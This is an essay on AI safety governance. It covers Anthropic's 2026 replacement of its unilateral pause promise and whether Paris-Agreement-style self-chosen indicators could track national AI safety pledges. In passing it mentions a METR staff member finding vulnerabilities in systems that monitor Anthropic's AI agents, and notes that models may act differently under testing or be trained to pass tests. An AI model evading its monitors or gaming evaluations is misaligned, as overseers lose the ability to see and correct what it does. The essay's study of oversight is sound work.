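All three studies rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose. They may agree on the leaders partly because those companies publish the most, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. Outside audits could help, and by May 2025 Anthropic and G42 had both pledged to commission reviews of whether they follow their frameworks.

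### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each. If the company could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company had promised to pause unilaterally and now promises to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also contains a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, outside review of those reports and an appendix on "commitments related to competitors".

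Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that the company had also hoped the industry would agree on the risks, but it never did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited a lack of effective regulation.

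The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. One Future of Life Institute reviewer judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic argues, plausibly, that a pause may achieve little if a careless company takes the place of a careful one. But a promise to pause unilaterally matters most when competitors keep going, because a company gives up much less by stopping when everyone else stops too. Anthropic removed the promise for the case where it would have been hardest to keep, so nobody will find out whether the company would have kept it.

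Anthropic did at least announce the change and give reasons, as the Seoul commitments require when a company changes its approach. The commitments still include a promise not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot control, but the clause on changes also applies to that promise, so it would be hard to show that Anthropic broke the commitments.

Anthropic's reporting arguably improved as its promise weakened. METR reviewed parts of the company's 2026 risk reports. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Outsiders may now know more about the risks of Anthropic's models, but the weaker promise gives them less to hold the company to when a risk turns out to be high.

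The changelog of the Responsible Scaling Policy lists four more versions between February and 8 July 2026. Stelling and colleagues gave the score of 34 per cent to a version from May 2025, which no longer applies.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint pause, and DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But a joint pause would require companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify. The proposals do not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

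## Whether self-chosen indicators would suit AI safety pledges

Several writers have proposed an AI agreement modelled on the Paris Agreement, and others want common reporting without the rest of the Paris design. They mostly discuss participation, targets and enforcement. The arguments below about indicators apply the climate experience to AI and, except where a source is named, go beyond what these writers have argued.

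### Proposals that borrow from Paris

The most direct proposal comes from Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, whose *What AI Governance Demands* (2026) calls for an "AI Paris Agreement" with voluntary commitments that governments update regularly. Drawing on nuclear arms control, she adds that states also need testing, limits and verification where political trust is weak. The agreement would therefore include common definitions, mandatory incident reporting, shared evaluation standards and independent testing of the riskiest systems. Political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignore their commitments, which nobody can do under the Paris Agreement.

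*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From the Paris Agreement* (2026) starts from claims in the literature that imposing goals on states does not raise participation and that letting states set goals entirely by themselves does not bring results. It proposes combining voluntary commitments, peer accountability and shared global goals, with separate layers for different areas of AI.

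Slaughter (2015) had already made the general argument in the month governments adopted the Paris Agreement, predicting that countries would try to outdo rather than sue one another, and that transparency would let journalists, activists and scientists publicise successes and failures.

Other proposals concern only the reporting. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and a minimum standard for what developers disclose. Both would be developed through the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day annual forum that does not draft binding treaties. In submissions to the Dialogue, CCG and GNI (2026) asked it to track performance against commitments while leaving each country room to set its own policy, and CFG asked for shared ways to measure whether rules are working.

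Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, draws the opposite lesson from climate history. Governments needed 21 annual conferences to produce what Perlo calls a "meager pact" with non-binding emission cuts, and AI is developing too fast for negotiations that slow. Perlo wants serious talks on binding agreements to start now, before experts agree on how large the risks are.

### The case for letting states choose

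Supporters can argue that self-chosen indicators would encourage more countries to take part. Kyoto's negotiated targets probably kept some large polluters out, while letting countries choose their own targets under Paris probably brought more in, according to Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*. Similarly, a government that distrusts foreign tests of its country's AI models might agree to report on an indicator it chose itself.

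Governments sign voluntary AI declarations fairly readily. More than 80 states and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) counts 49 jurisdictions that endorse a voluntary code with evaluations and public reporting. Whether these governments would publish figures on their own performance every year or two is untested. Letting them choose their own indicators might help.

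Broad participation also matters less for AI than for climate because so few countries build advanced models. A speaker told a United Nations session that American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. An agreement between the United States and China would have covered 94 of these 107 models, or 88 per cent. Other countries still have reasons to join, since they use the models and would suffer from an accident, but their reports could not make up for the absence of the United States and China.

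The second argument is that a common table makes it easier to follow progress on unlike pledges. Suppose Country G promises to test all its most powerful models before release and raises the share it tests from 40 to 70 per cent. Country H promises to increase its yearly spending on safety research from $10 million to $50 million and reaches $30 million. Both can fill in a structured summary, and both are halfway to their targets. If either stops reporting, readers will see an empty cell in the table.

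A reader can't tell from the table which country has reduced risk more, or whether either has. The competition Slaughter describes works only if countries can see who is ahead. Even so, the table gives a parliament in G or H something to question ministers about. Reports can also have legal uses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a court can read a company's reports under the Hiroshima Process as evidence of due care.

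Supporters could also argue that repeated reports would show which indicators are useful, so after a few rounds governments could drop the bad ones and copy the good ones. In climate policy, they can check an indicator by comparing it with emissions. If the number of electric cars rises for ten years and transport emissions do not fall, the number of electric cars was a poor indicator of progress on emissions.

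The nearest thing to such a check for AI is a record of incidents. If a model passes a test for cyberattacks and criminals then use it to break into a hospital's network, the test missed something, and every country that uses the test should know. Governments could learn a lot this way about frequent, limited harms. But it is a terrible way to learn about the gravest risks, because the first clear evidence that an indicator was useless might be a catastrophe.

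### The missing inventory

The main argument against self-chosen indicators is that AI has no equivalent of the greenhouse gas inventory to check them against. Country C could report a rising share of renewable electricity while it burned more coal, but its inventory would show the extra emissions. If Country H reports more spending on research, a reader cannot tell whether the figure reflects real progress or is just a flattering measure.

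A common measure of AI risk would be hard to build. We can count models released or computing power used, but nobody has the equivalent of an emission factor to convert these into risk. A litre of diesel releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide in any engine, whereas the danger from a model depends on what it can do, who uses it and which safeguards are in place, all of which can change after its release. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) likewise describes AI's impacts as harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in national strategic interests.

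The voluntary *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, from the 2026 climate conference COP31, calls for common methods to measure progress toward greener AI. Its signatories have units to work with because data centres meter their electricity and water use, but they have no equivalent meter for the risk that a model trained there will help someone make a weapon.

Defenders of free choice have a reply to each step of this argument. Their first reply is that the climate inventory is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because it can expose a poor indicator but nobody can make the country replace it. The inventory is still public, though, so journalists can use it to criticize a poor indicator in print, which the expert reviewers cannot do.

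They can also reply that states could keep an inventory of AI activity even without an inventory of AI risk. A state could list the most powerful models its companies have built, how much computing power each took, who tested them and what went wrong afterwards. The list would not add up to a single number, but it would make some misleading indicators easy to spot.

Finally, readers can judge an indicator without an inventory when the promise is to take a specific action, such as the developers' promise at Bletchley to open their models to testing. They cannot do this for a percentage or an index that the government constructs itself, because the result depends on what the government decided to count.

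### Four measures that states could share

A shared metric would need both a unit and a measuring method that every state accepts. Four candidates come up often. The ways of gaming them in this table are hypothetical:

| Measure | What it captures | How one could game it | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of a training run, a rough guide to ability | Stop just below a threshold, or train a small model on a large one's answers | Partly, from chips, electricity use and data-centre records |
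| Share of models tested before release | Whether testing happens | Count brief tests, or reduce the number of models that need one | Yes, if the list of models is public and the testers confirm |
| Incident reports | Harm that somebody noticed | Define "serious" narrowly, or discourage staff from reporting | Public harm, often; near misses inside a company, rarely |
| Evaluation results | How a model performs on chosen dangerous tasks | Pick easy tests, or train the model to pass them | Yes, with access to the model and tests its developer has not seen |

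**Training compute** is the number of calculations used to train a model. It is the indicator most like a tonne of carbon dioxide, because a calculation is the same in every country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes basing regulation on compute, with reports on how data centres use their chips and an international agency to monitor national regulators. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes one compute threshold for all countries, above which models would face oversight and audits. Both proposals use compute to decide which models need attention, and it is much better suited to that than to measuring safety.

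A country whose companies use less compute has not necessarily become safer. Training methods improve, so next year's developers may get the same abilities from half the calculations. A company can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model's own training run then looks harmless. Governments that measure compute in the same unit may also choose different thresholds. The EU's AI Act originally set its threshold at 10^25 calculations and California's SB 53 at 10^26, ten times higher.

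Outsiders can verify computing power at least roughly, since large data centres are hard to hide. The speaker at the United Nations session estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China another 15 per cent. But an inspector would need a cluster's records to find out what it was used for in a given month.

Incident reports come closest to measuring harm, but it is often unclear whether a rise means safety has worsened. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor that collects news stories. Part of the rise must be due to far more people using AI and far more journalists writing about it.

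Better reporting can even make a country look less safe when it has become safer. If 50 serious incidents occur in one year and companies report 30 of them, and the government then introduces a good reporting system, companies might report all 40 incidents that occur the next year. Reports would rise by a third while incidents fell by a fifth. A government that had chosen "number of reported incidents" as its indicator would therefore have a reason not to introduce the system. Mandatory reporting helps, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes SB 53 as the first law to require incident reports for frontier models. But companies can still report only the incidents they notice.

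**Evaluation results** are the most informative of the four when the tests are good. A result might be the share of dangerous requests a model refuses, or how far it gets in a simulated attack on a company's network. Two countries' results are comparable only if both used the same test, with the same tools and about the same effort. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

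Once every new model passes a test, the test no longer distinguishes worrying models from harmless ones, and testers need a harder one. A country that switches tests should also run the new test on its older models, much as a country that improves an emissions method recalculates earlier years. Otherwise, nobody will know whether a change in results reflects a change in the models or just the switch in tests.

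Someone also has to decide which tests count. The speaker at the United Nations session warned that the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks get measured and which benchmarks others accept. If American and Chinese developers wrote the common tests, other countries might reasonably suspect that the tests suited those developers' models.

### An invented testing pledge

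The share of models tested before release is the easiest of the four to put in a structured summary, and it resembles something governments have promised. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that in November 2026, governments, researchers and companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed an accompanying call, which the French group CeSIA criticised as lacking teeth.

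Suppose Country G's pledge is to test every new model above a certain compute threshold before its release. In the reference year, its companies released 10 such models and G tested 4. This year there are two ways it could report progress:

| | Reference year | This year, with more tests | This year, with fewer models counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above the threshold | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Models tested | 4 | 7 | 4 |
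| Share tested (the indicator) | 40% | 70% | 57% |
| Target | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the way to the target | 0% | 50% | 29% |

In the middle column, G tested three more models, which raised the indicator from 40 to 70 per cent, halfway to the target of 100. In the last column, G tested no more models than before, but the indicator still rose from 40 to 57 per cent because three companies trained their models with slightly less compute and three untested models fell below the threshold. If all six untested models had fallen below it, G would have tested 4 out of 4 and met its target.

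This can happen without dishonesty. The companies may have wanted to avoid the cost of testing, or they may have found a cheaper way to train. If the three smaller models are less dangerous, G has become a little safer. Someone who sees only "57 per cent" cannot tell which of these happened.

The indicator can also improve while the number of untested models rises. If G's companies release 20 models above the threshold and G tests 10, the share tested goes up to 50 per cent, but 10 untested models are now in use instead of 6. Climate pledges to cut emissions per unit of GDP have the same weakness.

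The climate rule requires a country to keep counting any source it has once included. This works because a coal plant stays in the same place for decades, but G's models are new each year, so there is no old model to keep counting. G would instead have to publish the number of models along with the percentage, and list models down to, say, half the threshold. Readers would then see that G had tested four models in both years and that three new ones were just below the threshold.

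Even the honestly calculated figure of 70 per cent doesn't show which models G tested. The three untested models could be minor variants of older models or the three most capable systems in the country. The indicator also doesn't show how good the tests were, since a model counts as tested whether experts attacked it for a week or someone spent an afternoon on a questionnaire.

### Rare disasters, fast change and secrecy

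Climate damage depends on total emissions, so it hardly matters if a country leaves out a source that makes up 0.1 per cent of them. But the worst AI risks may come from a single model. A country that tests 99 of its 100 models has an excellent score, yet the one it missed could cause a disaster.

Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that a government has been careful. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe in one country is 1 in 100 each year. The chance of getting through ten years without one is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. In a second country, where a careless government has let the yearly risk double, the chance is still about 82 per cent. If both countries published five two-yearly reports with no catastrophe, a reader would have little reason to think that one government had been more careful than the other. It would take almost 300 years without a catastrophe to be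 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk was below 1 in 100, provided the risk stayed the same throughout.

A two-year reporting cycle is also too slow for AI. If states copied the climate timetable, a report due at the end of 2026 could cover events only up to 2024, and a review might take another seven months. Some of the models it described would be out of use before anyone read it. Countries also miss deadlines. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that by September 2025 only 57 of 194 Parties had submitted new climate pledges due that February. Most of the others followed within about a year, which is tolerable for a pledge about 2035 but not for a warning about a model already on the market.

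States could instead file a report for each major release and a warning within days of a serious incident. California and the EU already require reports around the release of a model. A summary every year or two would still be useful for showing trends, but not for urgent news.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Publishing exactly how a model failed a biological weapons test might help someone make a weapon, a risk that doesn't arise when a government publishes its cement emissions. Indicators could also reveal trade secrets, especially in a country with only one large developer, where the national figure would be that company's figure. Governments may also leave out military systems entirely. Harvard International Review notes that critics have already faulted the Council of Europe's AI treaty for making exceptions for private and military activities.

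A state could send sensitive details to inspectors and publish only a summary, but other states would then have to trust the inspectors. The nuclear inspection system works similarly, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats it as one of the strongest precedents for AI, along with the system for chemical weapons. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, and the closest equivalent in AI is counting advanced chips. A finished model is harder to track because a copy fits on a few disks.

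The small number of developers does at least make monitoring easier. They release about a hundred notable models a year worldwide, so a small international staff could keep a file on each one, which would be impossible for every car exhaust.

### Four designs for AI reporting

The simplest design would give each state a free choice of pledge and indicator and have all states report in a common table. Governments could start quickly because they would not have to agree on a measure first. But states would then have the same freedom that companies already have. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds that self-reporting without outside verification is the only accountability mechanism for companies' voluntary commitments, and that companies revise those commitments unilaterally. Country G could report its 57 per cent, and nobody would see how it arrived at that figure.

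**Free choice with a small mandatory core.** States would still choose their indicators but would also have to report a few facts in a fixed form. A core of this kind might contain:

- each model above a common compute level, set well below the level at which testing is required
- whether someone tested it before release, who did so, and for how long
- serious incidents, under one definition
- any change in definitions since the last report.

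The Paris Agreement works this way, because each country chooses its own pledge but must file an inventory. Copying only the free choice would leave out the required reporting that makes it tolerable. The core would not measure risk, but it would reveal the trick with the threshold and show whether Country H's companies had released untested models while the government spent more on research.

Several proposals have a similar structure. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, suggest a broad framework convention with specific obligations where states already agree. Camelli and de Mooij want a disclosure minimum, which could supply the text of a core, and Palacio would make incident reporting mandatory. It would be hard to get the United States and China to accept even four lines. Each might fear that a list of models and their compute would reveal how far ahead or behind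 it was, although outsiders already publish estimates of both.

**A common menu.** States would choose from a list of agreed indicators, as they can now do for adaptation. This would save work for governments with little expertise, and readers could compare states that picked the same indicator. However, governments adopted the 59 indicators on the Belém list before they had methods for all of them, and an AI menu should avoid that order. An indicator such as "share of models tested" would be nearly useless until someone had defined a model, a test and a release. Governments would also tend to pick indicators on which they already did well, so a menu would work better as an addition to a core than as a replacement for one.

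Expert reviewers of AI safety pledges could be allowed to comment on whether an indicator is any good, which climate reviewers are not allowed to do. The World Internet Conference report, whose contributors include many Chinese institutions and companies, calls for an assessment of how far countries take part and comply, and cites peer reviews at the UN and the World Trade Organization as models. This suggests that some form of review may be acceptable in China, though a report by experts does not bind the Chinese government.

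A full right to judge indicators would probably deter governments, for the same reasons as in climate, but a narrower right might not. Reviewers could judge only whether each indicator could improve without the country doing what it promised. They could explain that G's testing share could improve just because fewer models were above the threshold, without calling G's pledge weak or its policies inadequate. They would need access to the figures behind the indicator, so this design also depends on something like a mandatory core. They would also need to be independent, which is difficult because many of the people who understand the tests work for the companies that build the models.

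Some writers think any pledge system is too weak for the worst risks, whoever picks the indicators. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a treaty with a safety protocol that sorts AI into tiers by risk. Low-risk systems would face no international rules, and higher-risk ones would need a licence. Developers could build very high-risk systems only in a joint international laboratory, and could not build extremely dangerous ones until sufficient safeguards existed. An agency would set the standards and monitor compliance.

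If a single untested model could kill millions of people, a report two years later is not enough. But a treaty with inspections would need the agreement of the same rivals who might object to listing their models, and negotiations could take years. Reporting would be a poor substitute for such a treaty, but it would be a reasonable way to prepare for one, because inspectors would need common definitions of a model, a test and an incident.

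*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines the two approaches. Its staged plan begins with voluntary disclosures in standardised formats and ends with verified limits on AI development, which are much stricter than anything in the climate regime. The danger is that governments stop after the first stage and cite their reports as proof that they have acted.
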